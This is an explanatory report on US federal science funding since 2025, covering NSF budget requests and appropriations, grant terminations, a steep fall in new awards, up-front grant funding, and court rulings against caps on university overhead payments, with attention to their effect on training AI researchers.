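# US federal science cuts since 2025 and the long-run supply of AI researchers

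## How federal money pays for AI research and training

The federal government pays for about two thirds of computing research at American universities and is the main source of support for more than a fifth of computing PhD students. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has cancelled and frozen research grants and tried to cap what it pays universities for overheads. It has also asked Congress to more than halve the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most non-medical basic research at universities.

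Over the same period, AI has advanced very fast, mostly on private money. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Observers disagree about whether cuts to public science can affect frontier timelines, meaning estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as doing most work that people do. That disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what public money paid for before 2025. The figure that campaigners quote most often about this holds only with qualifications that they tend to omit.

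### From Congress to the laboratory

The federal government budgets by fiscal year (FY), which runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year it ends in, so FY2025 began in October 2024. Each year the president submits a budget request, which has no legal force. Congress then passes an appropriation, the sum it gives an agency by law. NSF receives its appropriation in six accounts, described by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the research staff of Congress, in *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The largest by far, Research and Related Activities, held $7.18 billion in FY2025. Congress usually lets NSF divide that account among its directorates, each of which covers a group of sciences. A vote on NSF's total therefore does not determine how much computing will receive, and CRS had no FY2025 figures by directorate to report.

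NSF funds computing research through its Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE). A professor submits a proposal, and other researchers review it, usually on a panel that compares it with competing proposals. NSF staff then choose which proposals to fund, and they reject most of them. NSF (2018) counted 8,723 proposals to CISE, 390 panels and 1,819 awards in FY2017, a success rate of 21 percent.

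When NSF awards a grant, it legally commits part of its appropriation to that grant. This commitment, called an obligation, can come months after the appropriation, so an agency can have its full budget in law and still be handing out little of it.

The university formally holds the grant, while the professor directs the spending. The money pays for PhD students and postdocs, some of the professor's time, and equipment or hours on a computing cluster. On top of these direct costs, the university collects a percentage for indirect costs, which are shared research expenses such as buildings and administration.

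### Assistantships and fellowships

Most grant money that reaches PhD students pays for research assistantships. The professor's grant covers the student's pay and tuition, and the student works on the grant's subject, which is often also the subject of the dissertation. In 2024, 9,091 of the 20,604 full-time computing PhD students in the US, or 44 percent, relied mainly on research assistantships for support, according to *Primary mechanism of support for full-time graduate students* from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), NSF's statistical arm. Another 26 percent were teaching assistants, who are paid to help with courses, and 12.5 percent held fellowships.

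A fellowship is awarded to the student. NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship Program (GRFP) selects students in a national competition and supports them regardless of who advises them. CISE has a much smaller program, CSGrad4US, which had $8.5 million in FY2023, according to NSF's *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*. Fellowships also pay better. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university computing departments and industrial laboratories, surveys departments every year. Its *Graduate Support* reports a median nine-month stipend in 2025–26 of $34,000 for a full fellowship and roughly $27,000 for a research assistantship. Universities funded about two thirds of the fellows in that survey.

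Research assistantships tie admissions to grants because a PhD takes so long. Students who finished computing doctorates in 2024 had spent a median of 5.6 years in the doctoral programme, according to NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, and few grants last that long. A department that admits a student therefore relies on the adviser to keep winning grants, or on having enough teaching work to fill the gaps. When future grants look doubtful, the least harmful way to save money is to take no new student, since cutting off a third-year student would waste three years of work. A funding shock should therefore reduce the size of the next entering class first, and the number of new doctorates only five or six years later.

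### How many PhD students depend on it

In *Trump's budget cuts threaten AI research, top scientists warn* (Goldman, 2025), Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, said that academic researchers depend very heavily on federal funding. Universities often pay only a small part of their salaries, sometimes 5 to 10 percent, and grants, mostly federal, cover the rest.

Nationally, the federal government was the main source of support for 4,645 computing PhD students in 2024, or 22.5 percent, according to NCSES's *Primary source of support for full-time graduate students*. Universities were the main source for 61 percent, and other American sources, such as companies and foundations, for under 5 percent. Another 10 percent of students supported themselves. Excluding self-supporting students, 32 percent of those in the NCSES count depend mainly on money from outside the university,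 federal or otherwise. The share in CRA's survey, which provides a rough check, is 33 percent.

Cho's account and the national count can both be right. A research group with large grants is very different from the average department, and NCSES counts each student under one main source of funding in a given year. A student who teaches this year and moves onto a grant next year is counted this year as university-funded. The share of students who need federal money at some point in their training is therefore probably at least 22.5 percent.

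Economists have also tried to estimate how many doctorates would not exist without federal grants. Cook, Ghose and Khmelnitskaya, in *Federal Research Funding and STEM Education*, compared colleges, fields and years between 1971 and 2016 and concluded that federal grants generate 27.4 percent of doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem*, which covers nearly every American STEM doctorate since 1950, estimates that one more government-funded trainee means roughly one more PhD. If the same holds for cuts, universities do not replace the places that the government stops funding.

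Both results cover STEM as a whole, and computing may differ. Computing departments enrol about 83,000 full-time master's students, 77 percent of whom pay their own way, and that tuition gives the departments a financial buffer that a physics department lacks. But AI researchers also come from electrical and computer engineering, where 31 percent of the 15,553 full-time PhD students rely mainly on federal money.

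NSF supports more computing students than any other federal agency. In NCSES's *Detailed primary source of federal support for full-time graduate students*, it is the main source for 2,653 of the 4,645 computing students supported mainly by federal money, or 57 percent. The Defense Department supports 17 percent, the National Institutes of Health 7 percent and the Energy Department 3 percent. NSF is the main source of support for about one in eight of all full-time computing PhD students.

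### How much of the research depends on it

Research spending depends on federal money far more than student support does. Universities spent $3.96 billion on computing research and development in FY2024, of which $2.60 billion, or 66 percent, was federal, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures*. Universities contributed $857 million of their own money, and business contributed $188 million, under 5 percent, which is little for a field so close to industry. Across all fields, the federal share is lower, at 55 percent, according to Agarwal's *Universities Are the Second‑Largest Funders of Research*.

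The figure campaigners quote most is CISE's share of university computing research. In February 2025, CRA protested against dismissals at NSF in *Cuts to NSF and CISE Directorate Jeopardize American Leadership in Computing*, which stated that CISE supports "nearly 80 percent of fundamental computing research at U.S. universities." CRA's *NSF Budget Cuts Would Put the Future of U.S. Innovation and Security* gave the same share for NSF as a whole. CRA had been more exact a year earlier in *NSF FY2025 Request* (2024), which credited NSF with 78 percent of federally funded basic computer science research at universities.

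Federal agencies obligated $894 million to basic computing research at universities in FY2024, and $722 million of that, or 81 percent, came from NSF, according to NCSES's *Federal obligations for basic research performed at higher education institutions*. These statistics sort money by agency and field, so they do not isolate NSF's computing directorate, CISE, though it presumably accounts for most of NSF's sum. In its FY2021 budget request, NSF put CISE's share of such funding at about 87 percent.

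NSF's share depends heavily on counting only basic research, which the government's budget office defines as research that aims at new knowledge without a specific application in view. A good deal of AI research does have such an application. NSF's share is smaller in NCSES's *Federal obligations for research performed at higher education institutions*, which adds applied research, and smaller still in NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*, which also adds development.

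| Computing at universities, FY2024 | Total | NSF | Defense Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal obligations, basic research | $894m | 81% | 11% |
| Federal obligations, basic and applied research | $1,437m | 60% | 20% |
| University spending of federal money, all R&D | $2,597m | 35% | 44% |
| University spending from every source, all R&D | $3,956m | 23% | 29% |

The Defense Department's share jumps between the second and third rows for at least two reasons. The third row includes development work, and it uses what universities report spending instead of what agencies report committing, so the two surveys can report different amounts for the same project. The top row best shows who pays for open-ended academic research in computing. The third row is a better guide to the total volume of federally funded work on campus, where NSF ranks second.

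NSF, however, supports unusually many students for the money it spends. For every million dollars of the spending in that third row, NSF is the main supporter of about 2.9 computing PhD students, and the Defense Department of about 0.7. The comparison is crude because a computing research grant can pay a student enrolled in another subject, and a grant in another subject can pay a computing student. Still, a fourfold gap is large enough to suggest that a cut to NSF would reduce the number of trainees more than an equal cut to defence research.

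The most prominent funder of AI research within the Defense Department is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which supports ambitious projects with a possible military use. DARPA obligated $169 million to university computing research in FY2024, more than half of the department's $294 million. The Navy and the Army obligated much of the rest. The Energy Department, whose national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, obligated $73 million. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a newer agency modeled on DARPA, obligated $116 million.

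### The budgets before the cuts

Congress gave NSF $9.06 billion for both FY2024 and FY2025, down from $9.90 billion for FY2023. This is a small part of federal spending on research and development, which CRS's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) puts at $202 billion for FY2024.

NSF's Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) had a budget of $989 million in FY2024, down from about $1.04 billion in FY2023. In FY2023 it classified $344 million, a third of its budget, as investment in AI. Another $249 million went to its Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which provides supercomputers, data services and training for every science that NSF funds. Other parts of NSF also fund AI, and Congressional Research Service figures imply that the agency as a whole spent about $636 million on AI in FY2024.

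### Four routes to frontier AI

These sums are small compared with what the frontier labs spend, so if they matter to frontier AI, they must do so by supporting something the labs do not simply buy for themselves. The four candidates are people, ideas, academic computing power and independent scrutiny.

- Grants train researchers whom the labs later hire, and the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), from the last week of the Biden administration, judged that demand for AI talent appeared to be growing faster than the supply from American universities.
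- University groups publish ideas and methods that the labs can take up without having paid for them, sometimes many years later.
- Shared machines, including those that academics reach through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme that began as a pilot in 2024, let people outside the companies run experiments that they could not otherwise afford.
- Public money also pays researchers who have no stake in a lab's success to look for weaknesses in AI systems, for instance through Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, a security programme on which CISE spent $75 million in FY2023.

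## What was cut, withheld and restored at the National Science Foundation

Congress has rejected the deep cuts that the Trump administration requested for NSF. But the agency made only 6,218 awards in FY2026, down from 10,937 in FY2024, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *THE WEEK OF OCT 5, 2026* (2026). Awards fell by 43 percent, while the budget shrank by about 3 percent. NSF spread its FY2025 research budget over far fewer awards than usual, and in FY2026 it also held back more than $1 billion that Congress had provided for research. The cancelled grants that drew most of the attention in 2025 do not explain the fall, because NSF had made those awards in earlier years.

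### Terminations from April 2025

In April 2025 NSF began to terminate awards, meaning it cancelled grants before their end date. Griffin (2026), in *NSF in June 2026*, counted 1,752 terminations in April and May and attributed them to the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting office. NSF's own public list also has more than 1,700 entries. Grant Witness, a nonprofit that tracks disruptions to federal grants, lists far fewer in its *NSF Summary*, where the terminations listed by directorate add up to 1,043 awards worth $616 million.

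Restored grants probably account for most of the difference. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) pointed out in May 2026 that NSF had not updated its list since June 2025. In the meantime, courts had ordered the agency to reinstate some of the listed grants, including those of University of California researchers. *Guest Post from Peter Brass, Former NSF Theory Director* (Brass, 2026) estimated that NSF had restored perhaps a third of the cancelled awards. Taking a third from 1,752 leaves about 1,170, close to Grant Witness's total.

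The dollar figures are harder to reconcile. Granted AI, the company that published Griffin's post on its blog, valued the terminated STEM education grants at $888 million, while Grant Witness lists $323 million. One may count the full value of each grant and the other only the unspent part.

Education research lost the most awards and the most money. Grant Witness lists 417 terminated awards from the STEM education directorate and another 266, worth $78 million, from the directorate for the social sciences. Together, the two directorates account for about 65 percent of both the terminated awards and the money lost. Many of the cancelled projects dealt with diversity, a subject Ross says the administration has been trying to suppress.

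Computing lost 85 awards worth $45 million, or about 8 percent of the terminated awards. That sum equals 4.5 percent of CISE's FY2024 budget, and the grants would have paid it out over several years. A termination was serious for the affected research group because it could end a student's funding mid-project, but the terminations alone could not have had much effect on the national supply of computing researchers.

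Terminations then nearly stopped. Ross found only one new termination in May 2026, the first since 2025. A month earlier, NSF had suspended 18 awards at the University of California, Berkeley, without formally ending them. Public grant records omit suspensions because the government does not treat them as final actions, so NSF may have suspended awards elsewhere without outsiders noticing.

### Staff and leadership

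NSF has lost roughly a third of its staff since January 2025, according to *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder 2026), an essay by a long-time advocate for the agency. Brass wrote in April 2026 that NSF had hired nobody since the administration took office, and that Congress had restored much of the research money but not the staff to hand it out.

The losses include many of the agency's "rotators", researchers on loan from universities for a few years. NSF does not replace them when their terms end. The remaining programme directors have taken over programmes in fields where, Brass noted, they have no previous connection to the research community. Programme directors choose which proposals to fund, so the change affects the quality of decisions as well as their speed.

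NSF has had no permanent director since Sethuraman Panchanathan resigned on 24 April 2025. In April 2026 the White House dismissed all members of the National Science Board, which oversees the agency, and their seats were still empty in September. NSF has also replaced its 37 discipline-based divisions with sections.

One university reported that its proposals now spend an average of 207 days in review and that successful ones wait 395 days for the award, according to Agarwal in *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*. These figures come from one campus, and Agarwal works for the association of research universities, which is campaigning for more awards. Still, a 13-month wait is long for a professor who has to decide in the meantime whether to take on a student.

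### What the president requested and what Congress gave

Congress gave NSF $9.06 billion for FY2025. President Trump cancelled $234 million of this, meant for building research facilities, arguing that Congress had wrongly labelled it as emergency spending. That left NSF with about $8.83 billion.

The administration's first full request, for FY2026, was $3.9 billion, a 57 percent cut. According to CRS, CISE's funding would have fallen 65 percent, from $989 million in FY2024 to $346 million, and engineering and STEM education would each have lost three quarters of their funding. Spending labelled as AI would have risen slightly, to $655 million across the agency.

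Neither party's appropriators accepted this. The Senate committee proposed $9.0 billion and the House committee $7.0 billion, and in January 2026 Congress settled on $8.75 billion. The research account received $7,176.5 million, the same amount as in each of the two previous years. Widder calculates that, after inflation, the FY2026 appropriation is worth about 14 percent less than NSF's budget at its peak in FY2020, and about the same as its budget in FY2006.

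Three months later the administration asked for nearly the same cut again. The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) totals $4.86 billion, including $900 million for an Antarctic icebreaker. The remaining $3.96 billion is 55 percent below the FY2026 appropriation. According to Brass, CISE would again drop from $0.9 billion to $0.3 billion.

| NSF budget | FY2026 | FY2027 |
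|---|---|---|
| President's request | $3.9bn | $3.96bn, plus $0.9bn for an icebreaker |
| House committee | $7.0bn | $7.0bn |
| Senate committee | $9.0bn | $8.83bn |
| Appropriation | $8.75bn | undecided in early December 2026 |

Brass also pointed to NSF's projection that under the FY2027 request it would fund 7 percent of research proposals, down from 18 percent. The smaller budget alone would reduce the rate to about 8 percent, and NSF's plan to make awards slightly larger and longer would reduce it a little further. At 7 percent, a professor who submitted one proposal a year could expect a grant about once every 14 years.

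That projection assumes a budget that Congress has shown no sign of passing. The requests have mattered more for showing what the administration would do if it had full control of the money. In FY2026, it began to use the control it had over spending.

### The slowdown in new awards

Between FY2021 and FY2024 NSF made about 11,380 awards a year. In FY2025 it made 8,647, which Agarwal describes as the fewest since 1985, and in FY2026 the number fell by another 28 percent.

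NSF made most of its FY2026 awards very late. By 5 July 2026, nine months into the fiscal year, it had made 2,179, compared with an average of 5,865 by that date in FY2021 to FY2024. Ten weeks later it had made about 6,200, according to *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026). It then nearly stopped making awards, with almost two weeks of the year left and more than $1 billion unspent.

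In Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026), NSF spokesperson Michael England offered two explanations. One was the lapse in federal funding in autumn 2025, which affected the timing of awards. Brass mentions the lapse too, along with NSF's move out of its headquarters. He also blames the stopgap law that funded the agency until the end of January 2026, saying that such laws follow the president's request. That seems mistaken, since CRS reports that the law kept NSF at its FY2025 level.

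These disruptions help to explain the slow start, but they do not explain the final total well. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research, also started slowly in FY2026 but still spent its entire budget of around $34 billion for outside research. NSF was short of staff, but the remaining staff issued about 4,000 awards in the ten weeks after 5 July, so the agency could probably have committed more of its money by the end of September.

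England's other explanation was that NSF is concentrating on "longer awards with larger funding amounts," which reduce the time researchers spend on paperwork. By year-end, NSF had obligated $6.4 billion in FY2026, down from $8.3 billion in FY2025, and the average award had risen from about $960,000 to $1.03 million. At the FY2025 average, $6.4 billion would have paid for about 6,670 awards. Larger awards therefore account for roughly 450 of the 2,430 awards lost, and lower total funding accounts for the other 2,000 or so.

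NSF's spending has slowed, according to Grant Witness's data. By 5 July it had obligated $2.2 billion, compared with $2.7 billion at the same point in FY2025 and an average of $3.4 billion in the four years before that. Republicans on the House Science Committee disputed that there was a slowdown, and at a hearing in June they called the total NSF had issued "very commensurate" with previous years (Zhang, 2026, *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*).

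### The money held back

Published estimates of how much NSF withheld range from $1 billion to $1.7 billion, partly because they measure different things. *Nature* reported during the year that the White House was reserving about $1 billion of NSF's budget for its Grand Research Challenges, an initiative of the president's science office. After the year ended, the *New York Times* put the research money withheld at $1.4 billion, about a fifth of NSF's main research budget (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds*, 2026).

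The highest figure comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that releases appropriated money to agencies. In August 2026, OMB estimated that NSF would carry $1.7 billion of research money into the next fiscal year, according to the release document in OpenOMB's *Research and Related Activities*. The estimate covers all research money NSF would leave unspent for any reason, so it could easily exceed the amount officials deliberately set aside.

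Even the lowest estimate is far outside NSF's normal range. The agency began FY2025 with $142 million of unspent research money and FY2026 with $48 million, according to the budget tables the White House (2026) published in April. The tables also forecast that NSF would commit $7.2 billion from its research account during FY2026 and carry nothing forward. Either the plan changed between April and August, or the April tables did not reflect it.

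England told the *New York Times* that NSF had saved the money for its own priorities that fit the administration's initiatives. NSF has not claimed that it ran out of time. Some NSF staff suspected that the money was going to X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative that pays independent teams through milestone contracts.

NSF can still award its remaining FY2026 research money until the end of September 2027, because Congress gives it two years to obligate the appropriation. If it awards all of it, research spending in FY2027 could exceed that year's appropriation. But the money may go to different people. A professor whose proposal passed review in spring 2026 but was not funded gains little if NSF spends the same sum a year later on a White House initiative.

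The uncertainty itself also does some damage. Joshua Rosenbloom, an economist of science at Iowa State University, told Zhang that universities are more willing to cover a funding gap from their reserves when they believe it is temporary. They find it harder to justify spending those reserves when they cannot tell whether a bad year is an exception or a new policy.

### How computing fared

Congress had tried to prevent NSF from moving large sums between fields. In a report accompanying the FY2026 appropriation, it instructed the agency to keep every directorate within 5 percent of its FY2024 level, which meant a floor of about $940 million for CISE.

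NSF's spending plan puts all six of its traditional research directorates below the floor, according to Widder (2026) in *IMHO*. Together they lost $860 million, or 16 percent, although the total research account stayed the same size as in FY2024. About a third of that money went to the directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships (TIP), which NSF created in 2022 to turn research into products. This raised TIP's budget by 46 percent, to $901 million. Most of the rest went to programmes that span several fields, to administrative support and to polar research.

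Computing seems to have been cut less than most other fields. Widder gives the cuts as 40 percent for the social sciences, 27 percent for biology, 22 percent for geosciences and 17 percent for engineering, which together come to roughly $680 million. That leaves about $180 million in cuts for computing and the mathematical and physical sciences, or 7 percent of their combined FY2024 funding. Since each of them lost more than 5 percent, CISE's cut was probably between 5 and 11 percent, which would give it between $880 million and $940 million in FY2026. This estimate is approximate because the percentages are rounded.

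The number of awards CISE made fell much more steeply than its budget. By 5 July 2026 it had made 474, according to Agarwal, compared with an average of 838 by the same date in FY2021 to FY2024. Even after the late rush, the government's public spending database lists 1,087 CISE awards for FY2026 at the latest count, down from 1,560 in FY2025 and 1,919 in FY2024.

| Awards | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 | Change since FY2024 |
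|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of NSF | 10,937 | 8,647 | 6,218 | −43% |
| CISE | 1,919 | 1,560 | 1,087 | −43% |

Computing therefore lost awards at the same rate as the rest of the agency, even though the administration prioritizes AI. By early July, the shortfall at CISE had already reached 364 awards, more than four times the number of terminated computing grants listed by Grant Witness. The slowdown therefore matters more than the terminations for the training of AI researchers.

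A budget cut of 5 to 11 percent can reduce new awards by more than 11 percent, because NSF still owes instalments on grants from earlier years and new awards have to absorb the whole cut. But it is unlikely to reduce them by 43 percent. Money that CISE was budgeted but did not award presumably explains part of the difference, and a change in how NSF pays for grants may explain some of the rest.

### How up-front funding reduces new awards

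A research grant usually lasts several years. An agency can pay for it in yearly instalments or commit the full amount at the start, which is called up-front, forward or multiyear funding. Up-front funding doesn't change the total cost of a grant, but it takes a much larger share of the budget in the year of the award. An agency that switches to it has to fund new grants in full while still paying instalments on old ones.

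A hypothetical programme has $100 million a year and makes five-year grants of $1 million each, paid in annual instalments of $200,000. It starts 100 grants every year as 100 others end, so 500 are always running and their instalments use the whole budget. If the programme must start paying for each new grant in full upfront, it still owes $80 million in the first year on the 400 grants from the previous four years. The remaining $20 million pays for 20 new grants. Each year after that, another 100 of the old grants end, which frees another $20 million.

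| Year after the switch | Owed on old grants | Left for new grants | New grants | Grants running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $80m | $20m | 100 | 500 |
| 1 | $80m | $20m | 20 | 420 |
| 2 | $60m | $40m | 40 | 360 |
| 3 | $40m | $60m | 60 | 320 |
| 4 | $20m | $80m | 80 | 300 |
| 5 | $0 | $100m | 100 | 300 |

The programme obligates its full $100 million every year, so spending figures alone would show no change, but it makes 200 grants in the first four years instead of 400. New grants are back to normal in the fifth year, but the number of grants running, which determines how many students and postdocs the programme supports, is then at its lowest, 40 percent below its starting level of 500. It does not return to that level until the ninth year, which is long enough to affect more than one generation of PhD students.

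A research group that receives its full grant up front does not depend on the next four appropriations, which is an advantage when the president keeps asking Congress to halve the agency's budget. But up-front funding also means fewer new grants, so some applicants who would otherwise have won one are turned down.

Grant Witness (2026) found that in 2025 NSF committed all three years of funding for each new graduate fellowship at once, which took 2.3 times as much money per fellow as before. NSF awarded a third fewer new fellowships, though its total spending on them rose. At NIH, AAMC's *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026) counted 601 new research grants, worth $402 million, that the agency funded this way between October 2025 and mid-May 2026. The AAMC, which represents American medical schools, is concerned that the practice lowers applicants' chances of success.

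It is less clear how far NSF has extended up-front funding to ordinary research grants. The agency already paid many grants in full up front before 2025, so a complete switch would cause a smaller drop than in the example. The FY2025 figures suggest some shift toward up-front funding. NSF spent almost its entire research account that year, as it had the year before, but made 21 percent fewer awards, so the average new award must have taken up about a quarter more of the budget. Up-front funding would have that effect, but so would larger grants.

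Part of the decline should reverse within a few years without a policy change if up-front funding was the main cause, but the lower numbers will last if NSF has chosen to fund fewer and bigger projects. The agency's plans for FY2027 give little reason to expect a quick recovery. Zhang reports that NSF expects to award over 30 percent fewer grants in every field of the physical sciences and mathematics except physics, according to its calls for proposals, though the agency notes that these estimates depend on the appropriation.

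### The FY2027 budget and the next Congress

FY2027 began on 1 October 2026 without an appropriation. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December and, while it lasts, blocks a rule that OMB has proposed for federal grants. The rule would give political appointees control of science funding, according to Kovac in *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*.

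The House committee's bill would give NSF $7.0 billion, a cut of 20 percent. The Republican-led Senate committee's draft, published on 12 November, would give it about $8.83 billion, 1 percent above the FY2026 level. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) described the draft as a modest increase. If this year's negotiations go as last year's did, the result will be close to the Senate's figure.

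After FY2026, the total is a weaker guide to what researchers will receive. The Senate's FY2027 draft includes measures meant to address this. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that the draft criticises the administration for breaking the limit on cuts to individual directorates, rejects the closure of the social science directorate and requires NSF to publish its funding opportunities on time. The House bill has few such protections.

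The effect of these instructions depends on where Congress puts them. The 5 percent floor was in a report accompanying the FY2026 law, and such reports generally have less legal force than the law itself. Noam Ross, a co-founder of Grant Witness, told AIP that the contrast between NSF and NIH showed how important the restraints and directions in appropriations bills are for reining in the administration.

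Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. If the current Congress passes another stopgap instead of a full budget, Democrats will write the FY2027 appropriation, and the House's $7.0 billion figure will lose most of its support. They could also move each directorate's minimum funding into the text of the law, or set a deadline for NSF to obligate its money. President Trump would still have to sign the bill, and his administration would carry it out.

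In November, Bill Cassidy, the Republican chair of the Senate health committee, cancelled a vote on Jim O'Neill, the president's nominee for NSF director. As a result, the new Senate will probably also decide who runs the agency, according to AIP's *THE WEEK OF NOV 23, 2026* (2026). NSF's acting head leaves at the end of December, so whoever takes over will have nine months to award the research money left from FY2026 before the agency's authority to spend it expires.

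## The cap on overhead payments and the freezes at single universities

In 2025 four federal agencies announced that they would cap overhead payments to universities at 15 percent of a grant's direct costs. Many research universities receive 50 to 60 percent. Courts blocked all four caps, so the rates did not change, and Congress has since banned such caps. The administration also froze or cancelled grants at individual universities, including Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Those freezes did stop funding, in some cases for months, before judges ruled against the largest of them.

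### How a university gets its rate

A university negotiates one set of indirect-cost rates for the whole government with either the Department of Health and Human Services or the Office of Naval Research, usually whichever has given it more money over the previous three years. The federal judge Indira Talwani described the procedure in her ruling on the NSF cap, *Memorandum & Order* (Talwani, 2025). The university documents the shared research costs it has paid, and the two sides agree on a percentage that normally holds for two to four years. If an audit later finds that the university collected more than its actual costs, the government can adjust the payments.

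Each rate has two parts. The facilities part covers depreciation on buildings and equipment, interest on building debt, and operation and maintenance. The administration part covers central offices such as accounting and personnel. Federal rules have long limited administration to 26 percentage points, so at a university with a 60 percent rate, at least 34 points pay for facilities. Rates vary a good deal between universities. Yale's is 67.5 percent and rising, while Utah's is 54 percent.

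A computing department needs machine rooms with electricity, cooling and network connections, though not animal houses or chemical stores. Overhead payments cover most of these costs, along with some of the technical staff who maintain shared machines and the office staff who handle payroll and purchasing.

The university applies its overhead rate to a base called modified total direct costs. The base includes salaries, supplies, travel and services, but it excludes equipment, tuition and most of the money that a grant passes on to other institutions. In AI research, this means the university collects no overhead when a grant buys a $200,000 server full of graphics processors, though the university has to house and power the machine. A server that draws 10 kilowatts around the clock uses roughly $9,000 of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, before cooling. If the same grant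 spends $200,000 on rented cloud computing instead, a 60 percent rate would normally add $120,000 in overhead.

### What a 15 percent cap does to a grant

Supporters and critics of the caps assume different things about what happens to the money saved. The table shows a grant with $500,000 of direct costs at a university whose actual shared costs are 60 percent of the base. For simplicity, the base includes all the direct costs.

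| | 60% rate | 15% cap, same direct costs | 15% cap, same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | $500,000 | $500,000 | $696,000 |
| Overhead the agency pays | $300,000 | $75,000 | $104,000 |
| Total grant | $800,000 | $575,000 | $800,000 |
| Overhead the university must find | $0 | $225,000 | $313,000 |

Critics have in mind the middle column, where the research budget stays the same but the university receives 28 percent less and has to make up the difference. If $100,000 of the direct costs were tuition and equipment, which carry no overhead, the loss would be 24 percent.

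Supporters have in mind the scenario in the last column, where direct research money rises by 39 percent at no extra cost to the taxpayer. NSF justified its cap partly by saying that more resources would go to research itself. The Energy Department told an appeals court that every dollar of overhead was a dollar not spent on its core mission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Department Calls Blocked Grant Cap Plan a Crucial Measure* (2025).

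The supporters have a point over a single year, because a cap on overheads does not reduce the agency's appropriation. NSF could have used the savings to make more or larger awards. But the university's shortfall would then be $313,000 instead of $225,000, because more research needs more power and space. Over a longer period, the outcome depends on whether Congress keeps the appropriation at the same level. In the same month that NSF announced its cap, the administration asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by more than half.

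In the NSF case, the government's lawyers calculated the cap's effect the same way the critics did. In their example, a university with a 30 percent rate receives $130 for every $100 of direct costs, but under the cap it would receive $115 and cover the other $15. NSF's chief financial officer calculated that a cap would have cut $432 million from the overhead budgeted in the agency's FY2024 university awards. That is about 6 percent of NSF's research account and less than half of the lowest estimate of what the agency held back in FY2026. NIH, which spends far more on university research, said its cap would save over $4 billion a year.

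Universities told Talwani that they would cut research posts. The California Institute of Technology expected to lose 250 graduate research positions in the first year, and the University of Colorado Boulder said that 433 of its PhD students depended on NSF awards. Plaintiffs have an incentive to describe the worst case, and a rich university could have covered some of the gap from its endowment. Still, Caltech's figure is plausible, because departments short of money usually cut graduate positions.

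### The four caps in court

NIH was the first agency to announce a cap, and the other three followed within about three months. NIH argued that as much of its money as possible should go to research and that private foundations pay much lower overheads. The comparison with foundations overstates the difference, because they often let universities charge as direct costs some items that the government counts as overhead.

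| Agency | Cap announced | Trial court's final ruling against it | Case ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 7 February 2025 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
| Energy Department | 11 April 2025 | 30 June 2025 | 16 March 2026 |
| NSF | 2 May 2025 | 20 June 2025 | 30 September 2025 |
| Defense Department | 14 May 2025 | 10 October 2025 | 18 February 2026 |

In each case, the universities relied mainly on a federal regulation that requires every agency to accept the negotiated rates. An agency may use a different rate for a single award or a class of awards, but only if a law or regulation requires it or the agency follows a set procedure. NSF cited this regulation when it replaced every university's rate at once, but the judges held that the regulation did not permit a blanket cap. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2025) found that the Energy Department had violated the regulation,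 acted retroactively, and been "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without adequate reasoning.

The Defense Department's cap was potentially the most costly for computing, because the department funds more university computing research and development than any other federal agency. The cap also covered existing grants, which officials were to renegotiate or, failing that, terminate and reissue. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had called overheads "waste" and "bureaucratic fat". Judge Brian Murphy called this description entirely misleading in *Memorandum and Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (Murphy, 2025), pointing out that overheads include the supercomputers that researchers use to find defences against cyberattacks.

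In 2017 the first Trump administration proposed capping NIH overhead payments at 10 percent, but Congress rejected the cap, according to Harvard Magazine's *U.S. Appeals Court Preserves NIH Research Funding*. Since 2018 the annual law that funds NIH has contained a clause protecting negotiated overhead rates. On 5 January 2026 the federal appeals court in Boston ruled that NIH's later cap violated both that clause and the health department's own regulations, according to the law firm Venable's *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026).

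The administration did not take the NIH case to the Supreme Court within the 90 days allowed and gave no reason, according to *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026) by FABBS, which represents societies in the behavioural and brain sciences. The administration had already dropped its other three appeals, so all four rulings are final.

From May 2025, NSF put a clause in new university awards that would have applied its 15 percent cap on overhead payments to the entire award if a court later allowed it. A court declared the cap invalid, but the clause stayed in new awards until NSF's *Policy Notice* (2026) removed it with effect from 1 September 2026, eleven months after the agency had given up its appeal.

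### The ban in law and the universities' alternative

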